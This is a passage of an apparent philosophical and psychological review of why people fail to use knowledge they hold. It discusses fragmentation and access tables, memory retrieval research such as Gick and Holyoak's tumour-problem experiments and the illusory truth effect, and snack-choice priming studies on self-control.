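So far the host's values have stayed fixed, but Elga and Rayo suggest in a footnote that each row could have its own pair, ⟨P, V⟩, of probabilities and values. A person could then use a value in one situation but be unable to use it in another, as can happen with a fact. Egan gives the example of someone who eats a cake while thinking of how delicious it is but not of their health. Eating the cake is the best choice given the values the person is using, but Egan thinks those are the wrong values for that choice.

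This gives one way to describe the weighting failure of the host who remembers the allergy at the till and buys the cake anyway. Her probability of harm is now 0.98, so her values must have changed, and by a lot. If the harm counted for half as much as usual, at −500, the nut cake would still score −489.8. A harmless nut cake is worth 10 to her, and for the nut cake to beat the plain one, she would have to value a nut cake that makes her friend ill at more than about 5.9, which means her friend's health would count for almost nothing in the choice.

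Rows with different values might also describe Sam, who keeps drinking while he tells his friend that it would be best to stop. Like Ron at the chessboard, he could be drawing on one row when he talks and another when he acts. This probably won't satisfy a philosopher who believes in clear-eyed akrasia, because Sam seems to be aware of his reasons for stopping while he drinks and not only while he talks.

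Varying the values as well as the probabilities makes the theory harder to test. The same purchase fits a host who has forgotten the allergy but cares about her friend, and a host who remembers it but is not considering how much she cares. Asking her about the allergy at the till might not show which is true, since the question could move her into another row. Her other purchases would be better evidence. If she also bought a fruit salad for the one guest who can't eat nuts, she remembered his allergy.

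### Do the rows explain anything?

If an observer may add rows freely, an access table can fit any behaviour. A row for "choosing a cake on Tuesday at ten past four with three people in the queue" would match what the host did and predict nothing else. Elga and Rayo raise this problem and answer that the rows should be fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. The row for "choosing a dessert, friend out of mind" meets both conditions. It predicts that the host would have bought almond biscuits too, and that she would have put both back if someone had mentioned her friend. Egan still thinks the question of what should limit the number of rows is open and urgent.

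Norby thinks, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), that fragments explain nothing even when the divisions are sensible. According to the theory, people act on the beliefs in a fragment when that fragment is active. But "active" means only that the beliefs are guiding what the person does, so the claim is just that people act on certain beliefs when they act on them. To predict anything, one has to know what makes a belief active, which memory researchers already study. It depends, for example, on how recently the person last recalled the item and whether there is a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may manage it after seeing the letters "Sal". Norby argues that once psychologists have worked out these conditions, there is nothing left for fragments to explain.

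He also doubts that fragments match any real divisions in the mind. A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, although the same memory system stores both. Elga and Rayo do not claim that the rows of their tables match parts of the mind. They compare the tables to ordinary decision theory, which describes people by their probabilities, however the brain stores them. One advantage is that the same description could apply to creatures whose minds work very differently.

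Norby is right that the table does not explain why the host's friend was out of mind. Someone had to put 0.002 into that row, either by watching what she did or by knowing how memory works. But facts about memory are not enough to predict what she will buy. They might show that she is unlikely to think of her friend at a bakery, but predicting that she will buy the nut cake also requires knowing her values and a rule for choosing. By the same calculation, she would have bought the plain cake if she had suspected even a 1% chance that the nut cake would hurt someone.

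### How much can one row hold?

Access tables keep facts apart by putting them in different rows. Within a row, a person who is certain of some facts is also certain of everything that follows from them, because each row assigns probabilities to possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. If the host is certain in one row that this cake contains walnuts, that her friend will eat some of it and that walnuts always make him ill, she must also be certain in that row that the cake will make him ill.

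Because of this, the table does not cover every application failure. It can describe the host who bought the carrot cake if she could not recall the recipe at the counter. It also seems possible that she had both the allergy and the walnuts in mind and did not connect them, and no row fits that case.

Elga and Rayo try to solve a similar problem about logic. Standard decision theory treats people as *logically omniscient*, meaning that they see at once everything that follows from what they believe. Real people don't, but they do see obvious consequences. For example, someone who understands the word "and" should not think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny. With a single set of probabilities, however, a person who respects every obvious step must also respect the result of a long proof, which is a chain of such steps. If B follows obviously from A, and C from B, then B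 must be at least as probable as A, and C at least as probable as B, so C must be at least as probable as A. Elga and Rayo avoid this by dividing the steps among the rows. A person has access to an obvious step when they are attending to the sentences involved, and no single row needs to contain the whole chain.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this again credits people with too much logical knowledge. Suppose a student knows, all in one row, a few premises and a general rule of inference, such as that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are true, "B" is true. The premises are true and the rule holds in every possible world that fits what she knows. Every conclusion she could reach by applying the rule repeatedly is therefore true in all those worlds, so on this view she already knows it, even if the proof would fill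 a book.

One could block the argument by saying that no row ever contains both the premises and the rule. But then the theory could not predict that someone who knows "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will conclude that Rome has many fountains, so it would fail to describe the logical competence that Elga and Rayo wanted to describe. One could also deny that people know such rules in general form, but Bjerring and Tang reply that first-year logic students learn them.

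Elga and Rayo's best defence is that a person may not be attending to the distant conclusion, because their requirement covers only sentences the person is attending to. Bjerring and Tang answer that some further conclusions are built only from such sentences, and it is unclear why the person would miss a slightly longer combination of them. If the student knows that a rule holds for all sentences, it also covers those she is not thinking about. Elga and Rayo call their account of thinking a toy model and expect the details of what people find obvious to be messy. The objection seems to succeed against the claim that access tables already explain limited logical ability. It is weaker against the two-row table for the host, who needed only one or two steps and lacked the fact to start from.

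The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection in *Logical omniscience* (2026) that applies to everyday thinking as well as to logic. He describes making a chess move that let his opponent checkmate him in two. He knew that the opponent's bishop could go to the crucial square, which replies that would leave him, and how each would end. He had all the information but did not put it together. He says that in such cases people can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight.

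Fragments do not explain why the number of facts matters. If all eight facts are in one row, the conclusion is there too. If they are in different rows, it is unclear why the player can combine any two or three of them. An observer could add a row for every small group of facts, but the table would then start to look like the list of separate behaviours that Elga and Rayo wanted to avoid. Their account of thinking as a series of steps partly explains why the number matters, because eight facts take more steps to combine than two, and a player may stop early. But in their model the thinker never forgets anything, whereas a real chess player who has worked out the sixth move may have forgotten the second.

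*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in the philosophy journal *Manuscrito*, explains such limits without fragments. It describes a machine that receives two logical formulas and has a fixed time to turn one into the other by following a rule. The machine might have enough time to get from formula 1 to formula 2, and from formula 2 to formula 3, but not from 1 to 3. It has all the information it needs but not the time to process it. This could account for Schwarz's seven or eight facts, and for a host who has both the allergy and the walnuts in mind but is too hurried to connect them. The article does not provide a model of human thinking, which would need evidence about how much effort each step takes.

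Schwarz also thinks the answer lies in how people store and retrieve information. They may hold a fact in a form that is hard to convert into the one they need, or their memory may be badly indexed for the question at hand, as a phone book is for someone who has only a number. He suspects there may be no simple general model of these failures, because they could depend on details of the mind that decision theory leaves out.

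## Why does relevant knowledge fail to come to mind?

Schwarz suspected that people miss what they know because their memory is badly indexed for the question at hand. *Knowing What You Know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example. Its writer has plenty of funny stories to tell in a bar, but thinking "funny stories" does not bring them back. Each one returns only when something reminds the writer of it. The writer also finds it almost impossible to tell someone which buttons to press in a video game without holding the controller.

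### How a cue finds a memory

In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the principle of *encoding specificity*, which holds that a cue works better the more it overlaps with what the person stored. The students in Toronto had heard "crimes" just before "treason", so the category name was a good cue. "A word of seven letters" also describes "treason", but it would probably have helped less, because few students would have stored the word by its length.

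Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe the same process in problem solving. When people read a new problem, they notice certain features that remind them of problems they have met before. The host at the bakery notices prices, sizes and icing. She may associate the allergy with her friend's face or with an alarming evening in a restaurant, and little at the counter resembles either.

This principle is easy to misuse because one can always explain afterward whether someone remembered an item by claiming that the cues overlapped with it enough or too little. To learn anything from the principle, an experimenter has to decide in advance which cues overlap with the stored item and then test whether people recall more with them.

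### Why a large memory needs a partial search

Cherniak (1983) argues in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* that even a well-organised memory would sometimes fail to bring relevant knowledge to mind. He distinguishes short-term memory, which contains what a person is thinking about now, from long-term memory, which contains everything else. Short-term memory has room for about six items. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but the items in it are almost inactive. A person can reason from a belief, or act on it, only after bringing it into short-term memory.

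To act sensibly, people must recall the right items at the right time. Searching everything in memory would find them, but the chance to act would pass before the search ended. Searching a random part of memory would be quick but nearly useless. The remaining option is to store related items together and search only the group that looks relevant. This is fast and usually works, but it misses relevant items stored elsewhere.

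Cherniak gives the example of a man called Smith, who holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. Cherniak suggests that Smith fails to connect these facts because he has filed the first under ways of lighting fires, but is thinking of the match as a source of light and so searches a different file.

Cherniak holds that Smith believes both facts even while he looks into the tank. Otherwise Smith would change his mind every time he forgot something and change it back every time he remembered.

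Smaller groups do not solve the problem. Searching a very large group takes almost as long as searching everything, but if the groups are very small, people will often pick the wrong one. Cherniak concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality". The host's purchase was a mistake, but it may have come from a way of searching memory that usually serves her well. This also gives a reason for memory to be divided, which Elga and Rayo's access tables do not provide.

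The argument shows that a person with a large memory and a slow search must miss some things. Cherniak acknowledges that it does not show that people group their memories in the best way. It also cannot predict which things they will miss. In his other main example, many microbiologists knew at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin that moulds leave clear spots in dishes of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing. They did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak thinks they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, but his only evidence is that nobody made the connection.

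### The general and the tumour

In a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

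Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people this solution as a war story. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they reach the fortress together.

In their fourth experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test. After a break of a few minutes, they tried to solve the tumour problem. For 12 of them, the instructions included one extra sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint. Eleven of these students (92%) found the solution, compared with 3 of the other 15 (20%). Two of those 3 gave incomplete versions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the connection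 and used it. In an earlier experiment, 8% of people who had read no story solved the problem.

The students without the hint remembered the story. They had written down an average of 33.5 of its 43 parts, compared with 32.1 in the group that got the hint. All 27 students had recalled that the roads spread out from the fortress like the spokes of a wheel, the detail that makes the general's plan possible.

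These groups are small, but the difference between them is very large. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in a Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and again found that people did significantly better with a hint. The 92% is higher than usual, since about three-quarters of people typically succeed with a hint in experiments of this kind.

The two irrelevant stories might have interfered, so Gick and Holyoak ran a fifth experiment without them. One group memorised the general's story and then tried the problem. A second group worked on the problem for ten minutes, memorised the story and went back to the problem. The experimenters then gave the hint to everyone who had not yet used the story.

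| When people found the solution | Story first (17 people) | Story between two attempts (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the story | – | 10% |
| After the story, without a hint | 41% | 35% |
| Only after the hint | 35% | 30% |
| Never | 24% | 25% |

More people succeeded without a hint than in the fourth experiment, but the difference could have been due to chance. Ten other people memorised an irrelevant story between their two attempts, and none of them found the solution afterwards, so a break alone did not help.

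The second group's results suggest that forgetting to think of the story was only part of the problem. These people had been working on the tumour problem, wrote out the general's story from memory, and then went straight back to the tumour. The story must still have been fresh in their minds, yet most did not use it until they got the hint. Some probably had an application failure, because they had the story in mind but did not connect it with the rays. The hint would have helped in either case, since it reminded people of the story and told them it was relevant. To separate the two failures, an experimenter would have to remind people of the story without suggesting that it mattered.

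People find such connections more easily when the two problems look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often use earlier examples as guides to new problems, but do so much less often when the examples come from different fields and look different on the surface. We would expect this if the visible features of a problem are the cues for recall. A problem about a tumour, for example, may remind people of other illnesses but is unlikely to remind them of a fortress.

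### Errors that people know to be errors

People who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" often answer "two", even if they know that Noah built the Ark. Erickson and Mattson first studied this *Moses illusion* in 1981. Buttner (2002) lists the results of their experiments, all of which included a check that people had the relevant knowledge. People missed the error 52% of the time in the first experiment, which used only four such questions, and about 27% of the time in the second, where they judged the questions rewritten as statements. People also accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon.

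Psychologists call such cases *knowledge neglect*, and a shortage of cues cannot explain them. People who answer "two" to the question about the Ark must have recalled the right story. *The Moses illusion* favours a two-stage explanation, in which people first notice whether anything in a question seems out of place and inspect the wording carefully only if something does. Moses and Noah both appear in the Old Testament, and both received commands from God that involved water, so Moses fits well enough to pass the first stage. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead. The error about Moses is hard to spot because it looks so much like the truth, unlike the tumour problem, which was hard because it did not look like the general's story.

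People can miss an error even when they know the correct fact. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, point out that readers who accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean can later show that they know it is the Pacific. But missed errors can have lasting effects. Fazio, Barber and colleagues, in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested people's general knowledge and two weeks later gave them stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people gave some of these errors as answers to questions they had answered correctly on the first test.

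### When a familiar falsehood seems true

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect. After correcting for this, they estimated it at 0.37 standard deviations, which is small but well above zero. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to read and understand, and that people mistake this ease, or *fluency*, for a sign of truth.

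Repeating a statement can make it seem truer, even to people who know enough to judge it. Researchers had assumed that this happens only when people do not know the answer, but *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that it happens in both cases. A later study, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, found the same effect with claims that conflicted with people's views on climate change.

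The 2015 study also compared two accounts of how people decide whether a statement is true. On the memory-first account, they search their memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. On the fluency-first account, they sometimes go by fluency without consulting their memory at all. Let K be the probability that a search of memory gives the right answer, F the probability that a person relies on fluency and so says "true", and G the probability that someone who is guessing says "true". The probability that a person calls a false statement true is then

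memory first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that people know the answer well (K = 0.8), that they guess evenly (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. The two accounts then make these predictions:

| | Calls it true when new | Calls it true when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| False statement, memory first | 10% | 12% |
| False statement, fluency first | 10% | 28% |
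| True statement, either account | 90% | 92% |

When people's knowledge is this good, researchers can use well-known falsehoods, but not true statements, to tell which account is right. The fluency-first account fitted the 2015 data better.

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair to the memory-first account because it assumed that people retrieve what they know equally well for true and false statements. A true statement should be the better retrieval cue because it matches what the person has stored, a principle known as encoding specificity. Some of the "known" falsehoods were also not very well known, since a statement could qualify if only 60% of an earlier group had judged it correctly. Once Shechter and Klauer allowed knowledge to differ between true and false statements, the two accounts explained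 seven existing data sets about equally well.

They then ran an experiment with 198 people that included falsehoods so absurd that almost anyone would recognise them. Repetition made these seem slightly truer, but affected them less than plausible falsehoods or true statements. Only the memory-first account fitted these results. In a second experiment, 126 students read a sentence before each statement. For example, before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, while others read something irrelevant. The helpful sentences made people much better at telling true from false, but did not detectably change the effect of repetition. The memory-first account again fitted better than its rival, but neither fitted well.

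Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, cautiously favoured the opposing, fluency-first account. In three experiments, they told people in advance either that most of the statements were true or that most were false. The results of the third experiment, which had 240 participants and paid the most for correct answers, clearly supported this account. But Schmidt and Heck could not rule out a memory-first account that treats true and false statements separately. The advance information should have affected only guessing, yet it also changed F, so they doubt that F measures fluency alone.

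It remains unsettled whether people consult their memory first, but the two accounts differ less about unused knowledge than this dispute suggests. On both accounts, someone who calls a familiar falsehood true has failed to retrieve what they know, either because they did not search their memory or because they searched and found nothing. A better cue would help people whose search failed, but people who did not search need a reason to do so.

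Thinking about accuracy early does seem to help. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that repeating a statement has no effect when people judge its accuracy the first time they see it. This may be because they retrieve what they know at that point and later remember their verdict along with the statement.

### Remembering to do something later

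A person who plans to post a letter on the way home has to remember it at the right moment, usually without a reminder. Psychologists call this *prospective memory*. Bauernschmidt compares it to the tumour problem, because in both cases people have to recall something useful while busy with a different task. Unlike someone solving the tumour problem, a person with a plan already knows the stored item will matter and may know what to look out for.

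Whether people remember to act on a cue depends a great deal on whether their current task draws attention to it. Gilles Einstein, Mark McDaniel and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to decide whether words belonged to a category, and also to press a key if a certain target appeared. For some people the target was a whole word, such as "tortoise", and for others it was a syllable, such as "tor". People usually remembered to press the key for a whole word, because the category task already required them to read each word for its meaning. They missed the syllable more often, even though it was also on the screen, because the category task gave them no reason to attend to syllables. Looking out for the syllable also slowed them down on the category task.

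The host was in a similar situation if the cake's label listed walnuts. The cue was in front of her, but she was comparing prices and appearance, which didn't require reading the ingredients. She would have been more likely to remember the allergy if she had been choosing between a walnut cake and an almond cake, because that choice would have made her think about nuts. Because people can miss a cue that is in front of them, those who make if-then plans try to choose one they are sure to notice.

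### Inert knowledge

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained in *The Aims of Education* that schools fill children with "inert ideas", which they take in but never use, test or combine with anything else. Educational researchers later used the term *inert knowledge* for what students can reproduce in an examination but do not use on a problem outside it. In a 1996 review, Alexander Renkl, Heinz Mandl and Hans Gruber sorted the explanations into three groups. According to the first, students have sound knowledge but do not retrieve it when they need it, often because they have not learned when it applies. According to the second, they have stored the knowledge in a form they cannot use, for instance as a definition with no link to any procedure. According to the third, knowledge is inseparable from the situation in which people learned it, so there is no reason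 to expect it to carry over to another.

Gick and Holyoak's experiments were not about schooling, but they help separate these explanations. In the fourth experiment, a one-sentence hint raised the success rate from 20% to 92%. The hint added nothing to the story and did not say how the story related to the tumour, so nearly all the students must already have stored the story in a usable form. This supports the first explanation, if "retrieval" includes noticing that the story is relevant.

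People can have the right information in front of them, know that it might help and still fail to use it, because it does not match the new problem closely enough. In Gick and Holyoak's second experiment, everyone who read a story got the hint and could look back at the text, so poor retrieval cannot explain the results. Some read about the general's attack, and others read about a general who sends his soldiers down the same roads to put on a parade for a dictator. The two stories describe the solution in almost the same words, but the parade story has no enemy to overcome. Of those who read the attack story, 76% solved the tumour problem, compared with 49% of those who read the parade story. The same kind of mismatch may explain why a quarter of people in the fifth experiment never found the solution, even with the hint.

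It is less clear that flaws in stored knowledge make it unusable. In the third experiment, people had to think of a plan for the general themselves, and 22 of 45 had him split his army. Ten of these plans were imperfect models for the rays. Some did not make clear that the groups should attack at the same time, and others had the groups meet near the fortress first, which rays cannot do. Yet 4 of the 10 people with imperfect plans went on to solve the tumour problem, about the same proportion as the 5 of 12 with better plans. With numbers this small, only a very large difference would have shown up.

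The fourth experiment is evidence against the third explanation if "situation" means a physical place, because people learned the story and tried the problem minutes apart in one session, and most still did not use the story. The explanation is more plausible if "situation" means the kind of task. Gick and Holyoak suggest that what people learned for a memory test was "encapsulated", so they did not see its relevance when they had a problem to solve. But if knowledge were really tied to the task in which people learned it, a vague one-sentence hint should not have been enough to make them see that relevance. On a weaker version, the original task only supplies the cues that bring the knowledge back, and the third explanation is then hard to tell apart from the first.

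## What did the snack-choice experiments find?

In Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment, a one-sentence hint led most students to use a story they already remembered. Consumer researchers have tested whether something similar happens with self-control. Most adults know that fruit is healthier than chocolate, know a few ways to resist the chocolate, and could say why they might want to. If people don't use this knowledge because they don't think of it when they choose, then reading a few words about dieting, or remembering a time they turned down a cake, should change what they pick without teaching them anything.

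Several experiments found changes of this kind, but psychologists dispute how reliable such results are. Some well-known priming effects did not appear when other researchers repeated the experiments, so these findings are best treated as provisional.

### Healthy now, chocolate later

Laran (2010), in *Choosing Your Future*, ran four experiments on healthy eating and saving money. FoodNavigator-USA's *New research examines the psychology of food choices* (2009) describes one of them. Laran told participants that he was studying how people unscramble sentences. Some got sentences with words about health and self-control, such as "weight", "fit", "slim", "diet" and "nutrition", while others got neutral words. He then asked for their opinions on how the laboratory was run, supposedly as a separate matter. As part of this, they chose one snack to eat straight away and another for later (a year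 later, according to FoodNavigator-USA) from a list of eight healthy snacks and eight tasty but unhealthy ones.

The sentences were a prime, since they brought self-control to mind without offering it as a reason for choosing any snack. People who had unscrambled the self-control words were much more likely to choose a healthy snack for now, such as a granola bar instead of a chocolate bar. For later, however, they leaned towards the unhealthy snacks. Over the four experiments, information about indulgence had the reverse effect:

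| Information in mind | Choice for now | Choice for later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | More restrained | More indulgent |
| Indulgence | More indulgent | More restrained |

The choices of what to eat now fit the idea that people have knowledge about restraint and use it when something brings it to mind. The choices for later are harder to explain this way. If the words had simply reminded people that they care about their health, people should have been less likely to choose the chocolate bar for later too.

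Laran explains both results by activation, which makes stored information easier to use, and inhibition, which makes it harder to use. On his account, people follow whatever information is active when they choose for the present, but choosing for the future inhibits that information, so the opposing information has more influence. *Behavioral Consistency and Inconsistency in the Resolution of Goal Conflict* (Laran and Janiszewski, 2009) had already proposed that a "passive guidance system" steers people between conflicting goals without their noticing and determines whether a second choice repeats or reverses the first.

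The snack experiment has a simpler explanation. The same people made both choices, so the later choice may have been a response to the earlier one, not to the words. Someone who has just picked an apple may think it fair to have chocolate next time, and anyone who likes a mixed diet would choose the same way. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to let each person choose for only one date. If the delay really was a year, the later snack was also hardly a temptation, and a dieter could pick chocolate for that date without giving up much.

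The results for money suggest that a reminder can backfire. Laran gave the example of a shop that runs many ads about saving money while promoting things people buy well in advance, such as presents for a child's birthday. The ads could bring in more customers, but those customers might spend more on the birthday than they would have otherwise. If he is right, anyone who wants to encourage thrift needs to know whether people are buying for now or for later.

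The difference between choices for now and choices for later can reverse. In *Self-control today, indulgence tomorrow*, Ladeira, Oliveira Santini and colleagues (2018) compared people exposed to optimism with people exposed to pessimism. The optimistic group made more indulgent choices for the present and showed more self-control for the future. The researchers attribute this to how much control people felt they had, and they present it as a reversal of earlier findings. A theory that explains both patterns would have to predict which one will appear, and activation and inhibition alone do not do that.

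### Remembering past temptations

A person's own past is another possible cue. Mukhopadhyay, Sengupta and Ramanathan (2008), in *Recalling Past Temptations*, had people recall how they had behaved when they recently faced a tempting food, and then tempted them again. Over four experiments, they measured real eating, response times and hypothetical choices. The same memory had opposite effects on impulsive people and on people who were not impulsive:

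| | Recalled having resisted | Recalled having given in |
|---|---|---|
| Not impulsive | Tended to resist | Tended to give in |
| Impulsive | Tended to give in | Tended to resist |

Everyone who recalled having resisted had an example of restraint in mind, so a difference in access to such memories cannot explain why impulsive and non-impulsive people behaved differently. Non-impulsive people seem to have treated the memory as a precedent to follow, while impulsive people may have treated it as permission to indulge.

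Mukhopadhyay and Johar (2009), in *Indulgence as self-reward for prior shopping restraint*, found direct support for the idea of credit. In four experiments with imagined scenarios and real decisions, people who had held back from an impulse purchase were more likely to reward themselves later with something indulgent, but only when the earlier restraint was salient, so that they could use it to justify the treat. A dieter who tries to stay strong by thinking of all the cakes she has refused may be giving herself a reason to eat the next one.

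Recalling the *reasons* for having resisted reportedly helped both impulsive and non-impulsive people. This makes sense because a reason usually applies again. If a man turned down cake on Tuesday because his doctor had warned him about his blood sugar, the warning is just as good a reason on Wednesday. The fact that he turned it down is not itself a reason to do so again, and he can use it to justify eating a slice.

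This result would be the closest of these to the walnut cake example, since the host needed to think of why nuts matter and would have gained little from remembering that she once bought a plain cake. But people who are asked for reasons may think up new ones as well as recall old ones, or they may guess that the experimenter hopes they will resist. The result is therefore weaker evidence that they already had the knowledge and were not using it.

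### A recipe flyer in a supermarket

In a laboratory, people choose from a short list and know they are being studied. Papies, Potjes and colleagues (2014), in *Using health primes to reduce unhealthy snack purchases among overweight consumers*, moved the test to a grocery store. They handed some customers a recipe flyer containing words about health and diet, and others a recipe flyer without those words. Afterwards they counted the unhealthy snacks on each receipt and used a questionnaire to ask customers their height and weight, and whether they had noticed the flyer and thought about it while shopping.

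Among overweight and obese customers, those who got the health flyer bought almost 75% fewer snacks than those who got the ordinary one. Papies and colleagues reasoned that many overweight people intend to eat healthily but lose sight of this when attractive food is in front of them. The flyer gave customers no new facts about snacks. If Papies and colleagues are right, it worked by reminding them of a value they already held, and a dieting cue should do little for people who don't want to diet.

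The flyer worked only if customers paid attention to it when they got it, but they did not need to be aware of it later as they walked past the shelves. This suggests that a cue can affect a choice even if the person is not consciously thinking of it when they choose. However, the evidence about awareness comes from a questionnaire customers filled in after shopping, and someone might have thought briefly of a diet in front of the crisps and forgotten it by the checkout.

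Customers also chose how closely to read the flyer. Those who read it carefully may already have been more interested in their health, which would explain why the words affected only them. A 75% drop from a few words on a recipe sheet would be remarkable if it held up, since people who have struggled with their weight for years have usually seen and heard a lot about dieting already.

Even when a goal comes to mind easily, it may not affect what people eat. In one laboratory study of 124 women aged 18 to 25, researchers primed the women with tempting food and then measured how accessible the goal of managing their weight was. They used a *lexical decision task*, in which people press a key to indicate whether a string of letters is a word. People usually recognise a word faster if something related is already on their mind, so a quick response to "slim" suggests that the weight goal is accessible.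 *Sweet lies*, a study of weight-concerned women, used a Dutch version of the task. The word "smullen" (feasting) appeared for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for most people to read comfortably, and the test word might then be "slank" (slim).

The 124 women then ate snacks in what they thought was a taste test. Those with a more accessible weight goal ate less, but only if they were generally high in self-control. These women also felt less tempted, which seemed to explain why they ate less. For women low in self-control, the goal's accessibility made no detectable difference. Perhaps they had the goal in mind but gave it too little importance relative to the food, which would be a weighting failure.

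The researchers measured how accessible the goal was without changing it, so the study cannot show that accessibility caused anyone to eat less. But it is evidence against a simple version of the idea behind the flyer, that people need only a cue. The researchers concluded that women with low self-control might benefit more from making food less tempting than from making the goal more accessible.

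### Does self-control bring back knowledge or use up a resource?

Exercising self-control may itself be a cue, as words and memories are. A person who has just made an effort at one task may find it easier to hold back in another because the first effort has made everything they know about self-control accessible. Palma, Segovia and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control*, call this the knowledge structure model. They compare it to a switch and to riding a bicycle after many years, when an old ability comes back with use.

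The better-known resource model predicts the opposite. It treats self-control like a muscle, so that effort at one task leaves less for the next. Let E be the amount of self-control a person has just exerted and A their ability to control themselves immediately afterwards. The two models disagree about the sign of the slope:

knowledge: dA/dE > 0

resource: dA/dE < 0

Palma and colleagues tested these predictions on 119 students at Texas A&M University. Some watched a six-minute video of moving shapes and colours while trying to keep their eyes on a red dot at the bottom of the screen. Others did the same for 30 minutes, and the rest saw no video. An eye tracker recorded how much of the time each viewer looked at the dot.

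The students then made 80 decisions about whether to buy a product from a supermarket website or keep $5. The products included food, office supplies and home appliances. They sold for $10, though the students did not know this. Four of the decisions, drawn at random, were carried out. Palma and colleagues counted every refusal to buy as self-control.

On average, students who had watched either video bought less than those who had watched neither, which supports the knowledge model. But the results differed by how well students had kept their eyes on the dot. Those who had often looked away bought less after the six-minute video than with no video, and less still after the 30-minute one. Those who had kept their eyes on the dot also bought less after the six-minute video, but those who watched the 30-minute video bought more than those who watched the six-minute one.

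Palma and colleagues concluded that both models are right. A moderate effort makes knowledge accessible, but a long one tires people out. To find the turning point, they fitted a curve in which the log-odds of not buying depend on t, the number of minutes a student had spent looking at the dot:

log-odds = a + bt − ct²

With b and c both positive, the curve rises to a peak at t = b/2c, which came to about 16 minutes, and then falls. A peak at 16 minutes means that b = 32c, so the benefit compared with no effort is c × t × (32 − t). This gives 60c after two minutes, 156c after six, 256c after 16 and 60c after 30. Half an hour of staring at the dot should therefore help exactly as much as two minutes, but only because the equation makes the curve fall as steeply as it rose. The data support a rise and probably a later fall, but they do not establish a limit of 16 minutes.

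The later part of the curve has another weakness. Only the 30-minute group could look at the dot for more than six minutes, and how long each student in that group looked depended on how well they complied. Students who stare at a dot for 28 minutes may differ from those who manage 12 in ways that could also affect their shopping. Palma and colleagues reply that the less compliant students looked away on and off throughout the video, so they had not simply tired sooner. This makes tiredness a less likely explanation but leaves others, such as boredom or a dislike of following instructions.

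It is also unclear whether any knowledge was involved. Nobody measured what the students were thinking about, and watching a dot has no obvious connection with reasons for not buying a stapler. The students who saw no video had nothing in its place, so the first rise could have come from something else about sitting through a video in a laboratory. And if a student needs a $10 item, refusing to buy it for $5 might be a mistake.

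### Is choosing the cake a failure?

The snack experiments can be evidence about unused knowledge only if people's own values favour the healthy snack. In *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh argue that researchers have mostly taken this for granted. They reviewed 291 experiments on self-control and food from 125 articles published between 1998 and 2018. In about 96% of these, researchers treated either choosing the tasty food as a failure of self-control or choosing the healthy food as a success. About two-thirds assumed, without checking, that pleasure and health were conflicting goals for the participants.

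To test whether ordinary people share this assumption, Vosgerau and colleagues asked 413 people to imagine a Mr A who has finished his main course and is choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those who read that he chose the cake, 61.5% thought he would not see his choice as a self-control failure, compared with 85.2% of those who read that he chose the fruit salad.

In a second experiment, 805 people also learned about Mr A's goals and whether he expected to regret his choice. In some versions he was trying to eat fewer calories, and in others he had heartburn and his doctor had told him to limit acidic foods such as fruit.

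| Mr A's choice | People who called it a failure when it broke his goal | People who called it a failure when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | 81.7% | 9.0% |
| Fruit salad | 62.0% | 8.4% |

Vosgerau and colleagues mention the worry that these descriptions almost told people what to answer. They do not say whether it is right, because their argument is theoretical and does not depend on the result. They hold that a person's choice is a self-control failure only if it goes against a long-term goal that matters more to them and they expect to regret it. Someone has not failed to use what they know if they take the chocolate because they are not on a diet, because one small bar will make no difference to their diet, or because they want a reward after a tedious task.

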